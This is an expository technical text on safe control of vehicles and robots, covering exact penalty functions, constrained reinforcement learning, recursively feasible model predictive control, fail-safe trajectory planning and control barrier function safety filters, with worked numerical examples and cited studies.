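Optimisation researchers call a penalty *exact* if a finite weight on it gives the same solution as the constraint. The theorem on safe policies is an exactness result for failures that either happen or don't. For constraints that a controller can break by a little or a lot, exactness depends on the shape of the penalty. *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) applied exact penalties to controllers that plan by optimisation.

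Suppose a car would like to be 2 m to the left of some reference line, but the edge of its lane is at 1 m. The designer minimises (*u* − 2)² subject to *u* ≤ 1, and the solution is *u* = 1. Now replace the constraint with a quadratic penalty of weight *w*:

$$(u-2)^2 + w\max(0,\,u-1)^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = 1 + \frac{1}{1+w}$$

The car is 50 cm over the edge with a weight of 1, 1 cm over with a weight of 99 and 1 mm over with a weight of 999. It always overshoots, because close to the edge a quadratic penalty rises more slowly than the rest of the cost falls. With a linear penalty, the result is different:

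$$(u-2)^2 + w\max(0,\,u-1) \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = \max\left(1,\; 2-\frac{w}{2}\right)$$

If the penalty's weight is 2 or more, the car stops exactly at the edge. This threshold is the rate at which the original cost falls as the car crosses the edge. It is also the constraint's *Lagrange multiplier*, which measures how much the best achievable cost would improve if the designer relaxed the constraint slightly.

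*Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (Jerez, Goulart and colleagues, 2013) restates the general theorem for convex problems. A linear penalty on constraint violations gives exactly the same solutions as the constrained problem if its weight exceeds the largest Lagrange multiplier. This remains true if a quadratic term is added to the penalty. A planner with such a penalty satisfies every constraint whenever that is possible, and still returns a plan when it isn't.

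But the multiplier changes with the situation. If the car's preferred position in the example were 11 m instead of 2 m, the multiplier would be 20, and a weight of 2 would put the car at 10 m, far outside its lane. The weight has to exceed the largest multiplier over all the states in which the constraints can be met. Jerez and colleagues note that this bound is generally unknown and that designers treat the weight as a tuning parameter. A weight that passes every test may therefore be too small in a rare state where the multiplier is larger than in any test.

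Many planners for obstacle avoidance use quadratic penalties anyway, because the most common optimisers work best with smooth functions. *Embedded nonlinear model predictive control for obstacle avoidance using PANOC* (2019) calls them common practice and uses them to relax its own obstacle constraints. The designer can offset the overshoot by tightening the limit. In the lane example, with a weight of 99, moving the limit from 1 m to 0.98 m brings the car to 0.99 m. The required margin, like the required weight, depends on the state.

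A designer can also mistakenly penalise the constrained quantity itself instead of the amount by which it exceeds the limit. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is common in deep learning and give an example in which it can't work. The task is to minimise cos *x*, for *x* between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin *x* at or below 0.5. The solution is *x* = π/6, where the cost is 0.87. Minimising cos *x* + *c* sin *x* never finds it. Any *c* below 1 gives *x* = π/2, where sin *x* is 1, twice the limit. Any *c* above 1 gives *x* = 0, which meets the limit but raises the cost to 1. At *c* = 1 these two points tie.

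Their criticism doesn't apply to penalties on the violation alone, and the same example shows why. Minimising cos *x* + *w* max(0, sin *x* − 0.5) gives the right answer, π/6, for every *w* above 1.73. The Lagrange multiplier is only 0.58. Because the problem isn't convex, a weight between 0.58 and 1.73 makes π/6 better than nearby points but worse than π/2. Obstacle avoidance isn't convex either, since a car can pass on the left or the right, so a weight just above the multiplier may not be enough.

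### Limits above zero

The theorem on safe policies requires that failure never happen. It doesn't carry over to a designer who accepts a small risk and wants the best performance within it. Massiani and colleagues show this with two actions. One is safe and earns nothing, and the other earns 1 and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1, and the expected discounted number of failures may be at most 0.01. If θ is the probability of choosing the failing action, the constraint is 0.1θ ≤ 0.01, so the best policy has θ = 0.1. With a penalty *p* in place of the constraint, the expected return is

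$$0.1\,\theta\,(1-0.1\,p)$$

The best policy always fails if *p* is below 10 and never fails if *p* is above 10. If *p* is exactly 10, the return is zero for every θ, so the policy that meets the limit scores the same as the one that always fails, and an optimiser may output either.

A problem with a single reward always has an optimal policy that picks one action in each state. With a limit on expected failures, the best policy may have to choose randomly between actions. Forbidding failure altogether removes the need for random choice, because it only rules out the actions that leave the kernel, and what remains is an ordinary problem with a single reward.

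This seems to contradict a proof by Jiang and colleagues that, whatever the size of a suitable penalty on violations, the optimal policy is also the best policy under some limit on the probability of a violation. But the designer cannot choose that limit freely. In the two-action example, a penalty of 9 corresponds to a limit of 100 percent and a penalty of 11 to a limit of zero, but no penalty corresponds only to a limit of 10 percent.

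Some tasks of this kind involve no danger. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) describe a robot that patrols three regions. From the middle region it must move to one of the two outer ones, and from an outer region it can stay or return to the middle. It must spend at least a third of its time in each outer region and otherwise as much time as possible in the middle. If it always chooses between its two available moves at random, it spends a third of its time in each region, which meets these requirements.

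No weighted sum of rewards leads to that policy. Let a step in the middle earn 1, and let steps in the outer regions earn λ₁ and λ₂. If both weights are below 1, the robot returns to the middle at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the outer regions. If either weight is above 1, the robot goes to the region with the higher weight and stays there (equal weights leave it indifferent between the two). If both equal 1, every policy earns the same, so maximising the reward does not favour the correct policy over the wrong ones.

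The robot could also meet the requirement by remembering where it has been. For example, it could spend two steps in one outer region, one in the middle, two in the other outer region and one in the middle again. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give it such a memory by adding the weights to its state and raising the weight of any region it has visited too little. This approach is related to the methods that adjust multipliers during learning.

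The practical consequence is limited for collisions, because a designer who wants none can use a penalty if the theorem's conditions hold. But someone trying to hold lane departures to 1 percent of trips, or near misses to a fixed number per year, may find that every penalty gives either far fewer or far more.

### Random outcomes

Massiani and colleagues prove their theorem only for deterministic dynamics. They expect it to extend to random disturbances if the designer replaces the viability kernel with the set of states from which the controller can avoid failure under every possible disturbance. If no such state exists, as with the unbounded Gaussian errors discussed earlier, they consider it unsuitable to require zero risk and expect a penalty to harm performance.

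The extension needs at least one more condition. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at exactly 20 m/s, and its brakes will slow it at somewhere between 5 and 7 m/s². If it starts to brake 40 m from the obstacle, it always stops in time. If it starts *x* metres later, it crashes whenever the deceleration is below roughly 5 + *x*/8 m/s². Suppose also that each metre of delay reduces the cost by 1 unit.

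If every deceleration in the range is equally likely, the probability of a crash is about *x*/16. The risk grows in proportion to the saving, so any penalty above 16 makes it best to keep the full 40 m. But weak braking may be rare. If the likelihood rises steadily from zero at 5 m/s² to a peak at 6 and then falls, the probability of a crash is about *x*²/128. Saving the first few centimetres then adds almost no risk, so no finite penalty makes it best to keep the full 40 m.

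In the second case, the saving is proportional to the square root of the crash probability. With suitable units, a policy that accepts a crash probability *e* gains √*e*, and with a penalty *P* the designer maximises

$$\sqrt{e} - P e, \qquad \text{which is highest at} \quad e = \frac{1}{4P^2}$$

A penalty of 10 gives a crash probability of 1 in 400, and a penalty of 1,000 gives 1 in 4 million. Doubling the penalty always cuts the risk to a quarter, but the risk never reaches zero. The reason is the same as for the quadratic penalty in the lane example, where the first small violation reduced the rest of the cost by more than the penalty it added.

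A designer who can accept a small positive risk has an easier task. Jiang and colleagues show how large a penalty is sufficient if some policy has no risk at all. Let Δ be the difference between the best return without any safety requirement and the best return without any risk, and let α be the highest probability of a violation that the designer accepts. A penalty of Δ/α for each trip with a violation keeps the probability of a violation at or below α. If Δ is 2 and α is 1 in 100,000, the penalty is 200,000, the same as for policies A and B at the start. The resulting policy may be more cautious than the limit requires, as it is in the square-root example.

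If every policy carries some risk, the designer can at least try to make the risk as small as possible. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a penalty for tasks in which a failure ends the trip. It is

$$(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

where *R*_max and *R*_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step, *D* is the longest expected length of a trip, and *C* is roughly the smallest difference in failure probability between two policies. A riskier policy can gain at most about *D* times the range of rewards, and it fails more often by at least *C*. With rewards between 0 and 1, trips of up to 100 steps and a difference of 0.001, the penalty is 100,000. When policies can differ by arbitrarily small amounts of risk, as in the braking example, *C* is zero and the formula gives no finite penalty.

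A smaller penalty can be enough, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that it always makes the optimal policy unsafe. If one action reaches the goal for a reward of 1 and the other crashes for −0.5, the optimal policy avoids the crash, even though the formula gives a penalty of 1. They tested the method on a small grid with a pool of lava, where a random move sometimes replaced the move the robot chose. As random moves became more frequent, the learned penalty grew and the robot took longer, safer routes. It still fell into the lava more often because it started beside the pool.

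### Numerical precision and imperfect optimisers

In theory, a designer who doesn't know the threshold can choose an enormous penalty, but this is difficult on a computer. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) points out that above some weight the optimiser can no longer detect changes in the original cost. In single precision, which is common for neural networks, a computer stores numbers around 4.2 million to the nearest half, while the whole return from the task is at most 2 if the discount factor is 0.5 and rewards are at most 1. A network that estimated the value of a crash with a penalty of that size to within 0.1 percent could still be off by about 4,000, and errors that large can easily spread to neighbouring safe states.

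Large penalties can also slow down learning. Massiani and colleagues therefore expect the best choice in practice to be the smallest penalty that is large enough, although the designer usually can't compute it.

The theorem also does not cover policies that are only nearly optimal. If a crash lowers a trip's return by 1,000, a policy whose average return is within 1 of the best possible could still crash on one trip in 1,000. The proof treats the values inside and outside the kernel as independent, but adjusting a neural network for one state changes its output for others. Massiani and colleagues call it an important open question whether a finite penalty makes neural network controllers safe.

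Thomas and colleagues also ended up with an algorithm that their guarantee does not cover. They had extended the guarantee to learned models of the dynamics by assuming the worst outcome that the model allows. In their experiments, this made the policy too cautious and hampered exploration, so they used the average over several models instead. On simulated walking and running robots, the resulting algorithm had fewer safety violations than the methods they compared it with, at similar returns.

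Some widely used algorithms are designed in a way that keeps the probability of an unsafe action above zero. Soft actor-critic, for example, adds a bonus for *entropy*, the unpredictability of its choices, with a weight called the temperature. Its optimal policy gives every action some probability, including those that lead to a crash. If a safe action is worth 10 more than an unsafe one and the temperature is 1, the policy takes the unsafe action about once for every 22,000 times it takes the safe one. A car that faced this choice at every command, with ten commands per second, would take the unsafe action about every 37 minutes.

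Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove in *Viability of Future Actions* that a large enough penalty can make the probability of each unsafe action as small as the designer likes, but never zero. The designer can remove the remaining risk by always executing the most likely action, which is safe once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold. The penalty has to grow with the temperature, because a high enough temperature outweighs any fixed penalty.

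The entropy bonus can also correct a weakness of the original theorem. If the cost rewards arriving early and ignores hard braking, the optimal car brakes at the last possible moment, 33.3 m from the obstacle. This is safe only if the model is exactly right. If the brakes deliver 5.9 m/s² instead of 6, the car hits the obstacle at 2.6 m/s. An entropy bonus rewards states in which many actions are still safe, so the policy tends to keep away from the boundary.

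The 2025 paper tested this on a simulated pendulum, with a reward for leaning towards an angle it could not hold and a penalty for tipping past 90 degrees. Policies trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright, and it withstood stronger disturbances when they took their most likely actions. On a one-legged hopping robot, higher temperatures also made the policy more robust, but the robot hopped more slowly, and in some training runs it learned to stand still.

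## Planning under constraints

With model predictive control, a planner can forbid collisions outright instead of putting a price on them. Zeilinger, Jones and Morari, in *Robust stability properties of soft constrained MPC*, give the standard form of the problem that the controller solves for each new command. For the car, with current state *s* and a plan of *N* commands, it becomes

$$
\begin{aligned}
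\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}}\quad & \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c(s_k,a_k) + c_N(s_N) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & s_0 = s, \qquad s_{k+1} = f(s_k,a_k) && \text{(dynamics)} \\
& -6 \le a_k \le 2 && \text{(input limits)} \\
& g(s_k) \le 0 && \text{(obstacle)} \\
& s_N \in S_f && \text{(last state)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The function *f* is the model of the dynamics, *g* is positive in the forbidden states, and *S_f* is a safe set. To keep the numbers simple, let *g* = −*d*, without the half-metre margin used earlier.

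### A plan that ends too soon

Suppose the designer leaves out the condition on the last state and lets each plan cover 15 commands, or 1.5 s. At 20 m/s the car travels 30 m in that time, so the planner does not start slowing the car until the obstacle is 30 m away. By then, as calculated earlier, even full braking ends in a collision at 6.3 m/s.

The planner will usually do worse, because it brakes only as hard as its short plan requires. Suppose it minimises the sum of the squared accelerations. When the obstacle is 28 m away, the car has to travel 2 m less in the next 1.5 s than it would at constant speed, and the optimal plan starts by braking at 2.6 m/s². The next command is 4.6 m/s², and only the one after that is full braking. Each of these commands comes from a plan that satisfies every constraint, but half a second after the obstacle came within 30 m, no feasible plan is left. The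 car is then 20 m away at 18 m/s and needs 27 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s even with full braking.

A longer plan would solve the problem here. A 3.5 s plan always covers a complete stop from 20 m/s, so the planner would detect the danger in time. But the planner would need more computation, and in traffic it would have to predict the motion of other vehicles further into the future.

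The condition on the last state solves the problem without a longer plan, because the plan then has to leave room for the stop but doesn't have to include it. If the plan must end with *d_N* ≥ *v_N*²/12, the car may hold its speed for the whole plan only if the obstacle is at least 63.3 m away. The car covers 30 m of that during the plan and needs the other 33.3 m to stop afterwards.

The choice of *S_f* affects how fast the car can drive. The simplest safe set contains only states in which the car is stationary. With a 1.5 s plan, this would limit the car to 9 m/s even on an empty road, because it cannot stop from a higher speed in that time. *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) instead lets the car end the plan moving, up to a maximum speed, and reserves enough road to brake from that speed.

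### Why the next problem has a solution

With the last condition in place, a feasible plan at one step guarantees that a feasible plan exists at the next. Control engineers call this *recursive feasibility*.

Let *a*₀, …, *a_{N−1}* be a feasible plan that passes through the states *s*₁, …, *s_N*. The car executes *a*₀ and arrives at *s*₁. For the next problem, take the rest of the old plan and add one command:

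$$(a_1,\ a_2,\ \dots,\ a_{N-1},\ a_{\text{safe}})$$

Here *a*_safe is a command that keeps the system in *S_f* when it starts from *s_N*. For the car, this means braking fully, or staying still if it has already stopped. The states *s*₁ to *s_N* satisfied the constraints in the old plan and still do. The one new state lies in *S_f*, which contains no failure states, so the next problem has at least this solution. The same argument applies at every later step.

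The proof does not use the cost, so the car stays safe even if the solver runs out of time and returns the old plan with the extra command. A badly chosen cost can make the car slow or uncomfortable, but it cannot cause a collision as long as the model is right and the first problem was feasible. If collisions are only penalised in the cost, rather than ruled out by constraints, safety depends on the weights.

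The argument also works in traffic if the designer assumes enough about other drivers. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) plans two branches, one for contingencies, and uses the rest of the old contingency branch to prove that the next planning problem is feasible. Its safe set relies on a fallback such as controlled braking, so the proof assumes that, beyond the planning horizon, human drivers will not do anything that would make the fallback fail, such as deliberately ramming the car.

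### Model error and tightened constraints

The proof assumes that the car arrives exactly at *s*₁. Suppose it is travelling at 20 m/s, 33.3 m from the obstacle, and the plan is to brake fully. If the brakes deliver 5 m/s² instead of 6 during the first step, the car is then 31.4 m away at 19.5 m/s. It needs 31.7 m to stop even at 6 m/s², so no plan can stop it in time.

The designer can restore the proof by making the constraints stricter than necessary, with a margin that grows along the plan. Suppose the car may travel up to 5 cm further in each step than the model predicts. After *k* steps, the prediction may be wrong by 5*k* cm, so the planner requires

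$$d_k \ge 0.05\,k, \qquad d_N \ge B(v_N) + 0.05\,N$$

where *B*(*v*) is the stopping distance with an extra 5 cm for every step of braking. At 20 m/s, *B* is 35.0 m.

The same argument now applies with these margins. After one step, the car may be up to 5 cm closer to the obstacle than predicted, which reduces every remaining distance in the old plan by up to 5 cm. But each remaining state is now one step closer in time, so its required margin is also 5 cm smaller. The added braking command uses one of the steps for which *B* allows 5 cm, which restores the full margin at the end of the plan, so the next problem is also feasible. At 20 m/s, the guarantee requires about 2.5 m of extra road, or 5 cm for each of the 15 steps in the plan and the 34 steps of braking.

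With larger errors or longer plans, these margins can become too big to be practical. *Tube* model predictive control reduces them by correcting errors as they occur. The controller adds a correction to each planned command, in proportion to the difference between the real state and the planned one, which can keep the real trajectory within a narrow tube around the plan. If *x_k* is the real state, *z_k* the planned state and *E_k* the set of possible errors, the constraints become

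$$x_k = z_k + e_k, \quad e_k \in E_k, \qquad z_k \in X \ominus E_k$$

where *X* is the set of permitted states and *X* ⊖ *E_k* contains the states that remain in *X* whatever error from *E_k* is added. The planner must also hold back some braking and steering for the corrections. If the car may need 0.5 m/s² of extra braking to correct errors, the plan itself can use only 5.5 of the available 6.

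The guarantee fails if an error is larger than the designer assumed. Zeilinger and colleagues point out that this pushes designers towards pessimistic assumptions and overly cautious controllers. *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (2026) sets the size of the tube from data instead. A constraint can be violated only if the errors leave the tube, and the method bounds the probability that this happens anywhere in the plan. Because the calibration data could be unrepresentative by chance, the bound holds only with a confidence level that the designer chooses.

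*Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) repeats the earlier objection to limits that apply to each step separately. The tube's certificate avoids this problem within one planning horizon, but a trip consists of many horizons.

*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) addresses the earlier objection that an optimiser uses up its risk allowance. The paper proposes minimising the cost of safe trajectories only, so that a low-cost failure no longer improves the controller's score. This matters most for irreversible failures such as a car crash, and less for a building that gets too warm for an hour and can cool down again.

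### Rollover limits on rough ground

A constraint protects a vehicle only from events that the planner's model can predict. Baxter, Epureanu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* with a Polaris off-road vehicle weighing about a tonne. The vehicle had to cross a hilly park in Michigan without rolling over, hitting obstacles or leaving the path. Each run had a fixed speed, so the planner controlled only the steering.

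Their planner generates random steering sequences lasting four seconds, simulates each one, and uses the one with the lowest cost. On a recent laptop, it simulated 204,288 sequences per plan at up to 80 plans a second. Its safety limits, on rollover and collision, are steep terms in the cost rather than hard constraints. *BC-MPPI* (2025) describes this approach as the simplest way to handle safety in a closely related family of sampling planners.

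The penalty terms are steep enough to act almost like hard constraints. Each second of driving adds 5 units to the plan's cost, and each metre left to the goal at the end of the plan adds 15. Being exactly at a safety limit adds a million units a second, so a single 5 ms simulation step there adds 5,000 units, as much as ending the plan 333 m further from the goal. The penalty rises quadratically from zero, starting shortly before the limit (25 cm before it for obstacles), so the small overshoot that a quadratic penalty allows falls mostly inside this margin.

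Baxter and colleagues compared two planners with the same weights and obstacle limits but different vehicle models and rollover limits. The baseline models the ground under the vehicle as flat and leaves out the suspension. It limits sideways acceleration to 5.0 m/s², the level at which the vehicle would tip over on flat ground. The new planner models a body that can roll, pitch and bounce on four springs. It requires the energy still needed to tip the vehicle over to stay above zero. Requiring the wheels to stay on the ground would have been too strict, because wheels often lift harmlessly on rutted tracks.

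In the physical trials, the baseline's rollover limit could never take effect. Its model caps the tyres' sideways force at the friction coefficient times the vehicle's weight. The coefficient at the test site was about 0.4, so the model could not predict a sideways acceleration above 3.9 m/s², which is below the rollover limit. A real vehicle can still roll over there if it drives a wheel into a bank, but no penalty weight would have made the baseline avoid this. In the simulated trials, the coefficient was 0.6, so the limit could take effect.

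The researchers ran 9,900 simulated trials at 5 to 10 m/s, with 50 runs per planner for each of 99 combinations of route, speed and terrain detail. They plot the rollover rates as curves and give no overall total. Wherever the curves differed by more than the statistical uncertainty, the new planner rolled over less often. Its success rate, the share of runs that reached the goal without a rollover or collision, was higher in 52 percent of the combinations, lower in 8 percent and tied in the rest.

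In the 48 physical trials, at 4 to 5.5 m/s, the new planner succeeded in all 24 of its runs and the baseline in 23 of 24. In the baseline's one failure, the vehicle slid wide after a bumpy ridge and headed for some trees, and the safety driver took over. A difference of one run could easily be chance, so the evidence on rollovers comes from the simulations.

Because the model and the rollover limit changed together, the study doesn't show how much each contributed to the new planner's advantage. The new planner kept an advantage when both planners received the same smoothed map, so more detailed terrain data was not the only cause. Both planners often failed at the highest speeds. Neither could slow the vehicle, and neither constrained the final state of its plan, so a plan could end where no steering would prevent a rollover.

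### When no plan meets every constraint

Traffic can break the assumptions that recursive feasibility depends on, as in the earlier example of the load falling off a lorry. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests driving models by inserting obstacles into the car's path. With a look-ahead time of half a second, even braking at 8 m/s² could not avoid the obstacle in 22 percent of the cases in one of its datasets and 28 percent in the other. In such cases, hard constraints alone leave the car without a plan.

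The usual remedy is to soften the obstacle constraint. The planner may then exceed the limit at each step by an amount called a *slack variable*, which is penalised. If the penalty is large enough, the planner exceeds the limit only when it has to, as with the exact penalties described earlier.

Slack variables can undermine other guarantees. Zeilinger and colleagues note that the ordinary version does not guarantee stability or constraint satisfaction, even with a perfect model. The standard stability proof shows that the optimal cost falls at every step, but it fails once the cost includes penalties for slack. They repair the proof for linear systems by adding a second kind of slack, shared by all steps, that relaxes the constraints just enough to contain the set in which the plan must end. The adapted proof shows that the system settles, but not that it never violates a constraint on the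 way.

Slack may also be a poor measure of how bad a collision is. If it measures how far the car's planned path overlaps the obstacle, a plan that overlaps it by 10 cm at 15 m/s scores better than one that overlaps it by 1 m at 2 m/s, although most people would choose the slower impact.

A designer can avoid this by softening only the less important constraints. *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems* (2025) relaxes constraints by priority but still requires each plan to end in a set of states that the system can stay in despite disturbances. *Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications* (2025) applies the method to cars.

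In *MPC with Integrated Evasive Maneuvers for Failure-safe Automated Driving*, Skibik, Vinod and colleagues (2023) relax comfort and traffic rules only in an emergency. The normal plan follows these rules and must also keep the vehicle in states from which an evasive manoeuvre would succeed if one of a list of foreseen failures occurred. The evasive manoeuvre may brake or steer harder and use the shoulder, but it must avoid the danger zone.

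### Keeping a verified stop in reserve

Pek and Althoff, at the Technical University of Munich, developed a planner that always has a safe manoeuvre ready (*Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*). Any other planner can propose the initial trajectory, which may be based on what other drivers will most likely do. The program then computes every position that those drivers could legally reach. It finds the last moment on the proposed trajectory at which the car could still avoid all of those positions, and plans a *fail-safe trajectory* from there. On this trajectory, the car brakes or swerves and ends in a state in which it can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.

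The car may execute a proposal only up to that last moment, and only if the program has found a fail-safe trajectory for the car to follow afterwards. The safety proof is again by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. It then follows the next proposal if the program can verify it, and otherwise continues with the last verified trajectory, including its fail-safe part. That trajectory serves the same purpose as the remainder of the old plan in the proof of recursive feasibility, but here the planner can propose trajectories without taking the constraints into account.

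To make this fast enough, Pek and Althoff plan the forward and sideways motion separately, each as a convex problem. The required stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so they approximate this curve with straight segments that never underestimate the distance. They use slack variables only for comfort, to penalise hard braking. The collision constraints and the physical braking limit cannot be relaxed. In three tests they describe in detail, verification took between 13 and 26 ms.

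They ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series, and the car stayed safe in all of them. In one, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds, swung the steering from side to side and accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam car. The fail-safe trajectory took over after seven seconds and stopped the BMW just short of the foam car. In another experiment, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the real car swerved onto the shoulder. Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, reports that vehicles also stayed safe in simulations with planners that ignored other traffic or used machine learning. The driving tests show that a real car can carry out these manoeuvres, but they are weaker evidence about sensing, since the moving traffic was partly or wholly simulated.

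The researchers also checked whether the method would intervene too often by running it on recordings of a human driver on a 17 km route near Munich. On the drive with the most interventions, it rejected 101 of 6,157 situations, or 1.64 percent. They judged 47 of the rejections justified, mostly because the driver was following too closely. The other 54 were false alarms, caused mainly by right-of-way rules missing from the model and by numerical failures in the solver. The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 s and slowed the car by 30 percent.

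The guarantee covers only collisions that the car would cause. If another driver breaks the rules, a collision may still happen, and Pek and Althoff say only that the car would provably not be at fault. For instance, their planner ignores vehicles behind it in its own lane, because the law requires them to keep their distance. A tailgater could therefore hit the car when it brakes. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) objects more generally that a fail-safe manoeuvre can itself provoke a collision when others don't follow the rules.

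Later systems use the same idea with other planners. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a language model to suggest driving actions, checks them in turn until it can verify one, and computes fail-safe solutions in parallel. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) handles road users that may be hidden from view. The car follows an optimistic plan only if it will still have a safe fallback at the next step, whatever other road users do within the assumed limits.

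These systems keep the emergency manoeuvre separate from the plan it protects. Taş and colleagues distinguish this from what they call a *fallback*, where the planner optimises the trajectory while ensuring that an emergency manoeuvre remains possible. A separate fail-safe step can only accept, reject or shorten a trajectory. A planner with a built-in fallback can adjust the trajectory early, for example by slowing slightly before a blind junction, instead of braking hard later.

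### Minimising the probability of a collision

A stored emergency manoeuvre is safe only under the predictions used to compute it. If another driver does something outside those predictions, it may no longer be the best option. Benciolini, Fink and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Non-Conservative Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving*, therefore choose a new plan in this situation. Their controller uses the first of these options that is available:

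1. An efficient plan that accepts a small probability of collision at each step, if a plan with no risk would still exist after its first command.
2. A plan with no risk under the assumed limits on what others will do.
3. The plan with the lowest probability of collision.

As long as the other drivers stay within the assumed limits, the first two options are enough, because the check made at one step guarantees that a risk-free plan exists at the next. The third is for when someone has already broken the assumptions. It covers the whole planning horizon, because reducing the risk too much in the first few steps can raise it later. An earlier version, *Minimization of Constraint Violation Probability in Model Predictive Control* (2020), minimised the probability of a constraint violation for the next step only. Computing the exact probability takes too long, so Benciolini and colleagues replace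 it with a quadratic approximation.

The researchers tested the controller in two simulated highway scenarios. In one, the traffic ahead stopped more abruptly than the assumptions allowed. The controller braked and steered left, as several human drivers had done in the recorded traffic, while a version that relied on a stored fail-safe trajectory braked in the middle of its lane. The new controller also needed less computing time, 10 ms compared with 23 ms, because it only has to check that a safe plan exists, without computing one. The tests compared driving costs and computing times but not collision rates, and two selected scenarios cannot show how many accidents the method would prevent.

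The third option also minimises an average, since the probability of a collision is an expected value. But the controller uses this option only when no plan satisfies the constraint, so it never accepts a small risk for a faster trip when a plan with no risk is available. The one exception is the first option, which accepts some predicted risk for efficiency, but only if the car could still avoid a collision afterwards. Time and comfort decide between plans in the first two options and have no influence in the third.

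Collision probability alone is still a poor objective when a collision is certain. Suppose that, in the fallen-load example, other vehicles block both neighbouring lanes. Every plan then has a collision probability of 1, so minimising that probability does not favour braking, even though full braking would reduce the impact speed from 20 to 10 m/s and the energy to a quarter. The 2020 paper recommended considering severity when a collision is inevitable.

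In a harder example, Benciolini and colleagues compare two trajectories. The first has a 40 percent probability of a collision with a severity of 10 percent, and the second has a 30 percent probability of a collision with a severity of 20 percent. Minimising the probability of collision selects the second, although its expected severity is higher, at 6 percent compared with 4 percent for the first.

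Newer methods calculate expected severity directly. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) averages it over the possible positions, headings and speeds of the other vehicle. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) presents a method that can weight side impacts differently from other collisions and runs fast enough for real-time planning. The weights determine which collision the planner selects when the car cannot avoid them all, and Benciolini and colleagues regard that selection as both an ethical and a technical question.

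## Correcting unsafe commands at run time

The planners described so far account for constraints while searching for a plan. A designer can also leave the controller unchanged and add a *safety filter*, which checks each command just before the vehicle executes it. *Safety with Agency* (2025) defines a safety filter as a supervisor that continuously monitors a system and adjusts its planned actions when necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure. *Physical AI* (2026) divides the filter into a monitor, which evaluates each proposed command, and a mechanism that replaces the unsafe ones. The proposed commands may come from a linear-quadratic regulator, a neural network or a human driver.

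The controller can then minimise average cost while the filter enforces the constraint. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) point out in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* that keeping the system safe, which is all the filter has to do, is generally easier than finding the best policy.

### The barrier condition

The least restrictive filter passes every command while the car is inside the viability kernel and brakes fully at the boundary. The car would then approach the obstacle at 20 m/s and brake as hard as it can from 33.3 m away, but it can easily pass that point between two commands. A *control barrier function* makes the car slow down earlier and more gradually.

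The spare distance *h* = *d* − *v*²/12 is positive inside the kernel and zero on its boundary. Nagumo's theorem only requires that *h* does not fall at the boundary. Some earlier barrier methods applied the same requirement throughout the safe set, which would be useless for the car. Since *h* changes at the rate −*v*(1 + *a*/6), a moving car can keep it from falling only by braking fully, even if the obstacle is a kilometre away. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use a weaker condition:

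$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$$

Here α is an increasing function that is zero when *h* is zero. The simplest choice is α(*h*) = *kh*, where *k* is a positive constant. The spare distance *h* can then shrink quickly far from the boundary but only slowly near it. Even if it shrinks as fast as the condition allows, it follows *h*(0)e^(−*kt*), which never reaches zero, so a car that starts in the safe set stays in it.

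A function *h* is a control barrier function if, in every state, some permitted command satisfies this condition. Ames, Coogan and colleagues review the theory in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019). Under mild technical assumptions, any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies the condition keeps the system in the set. Conversely, if the set is closed and bounded and some controller can keep the system in it, then *h* meets the condition there for some α.

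The filter looks for the command closest to the proposed one, *a*_prop, that satisfies the condition. For dynamics of the form *ṡ* = *f*(*s*) + *G*(*s*)*a*, this gives

$$\min_a\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|a - a_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(s)\cdot\big[f(s)+G(s)\,a\big] \ge -\alpha(h(s))$$

This is a *quadratic programme*, because the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in *a*. Computers solve these very quickly. Ames and colleagues (2016) mention related controllers that ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on walking robots and scale cars.

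For the car, with a rate of 1 per second, the condition becomes

$$-v\left(1+\frac{a}{6}\right) \ge -h \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a \le 6\left(\frac{h}{v}-1\right)$$

At 20 m/s and 60 m from the obstacle, *h* is 26.7 m and the acceleration limit is 2 m/s², which is the most the car can accelerate, so the filter changes nothing. At 53.3 m the limit is zero, and a car that has been holding its speed must begin to slow. A car still travelling at 20 m/s would have to brake at 4 m/s² or more at 40 m, and fully at 33.3 m. If the controller keeps commanding a constant speed, the filter's braking builds up to about 5.4 m/s² and then eases off, and the car creeps towards the obstacle without touching it.

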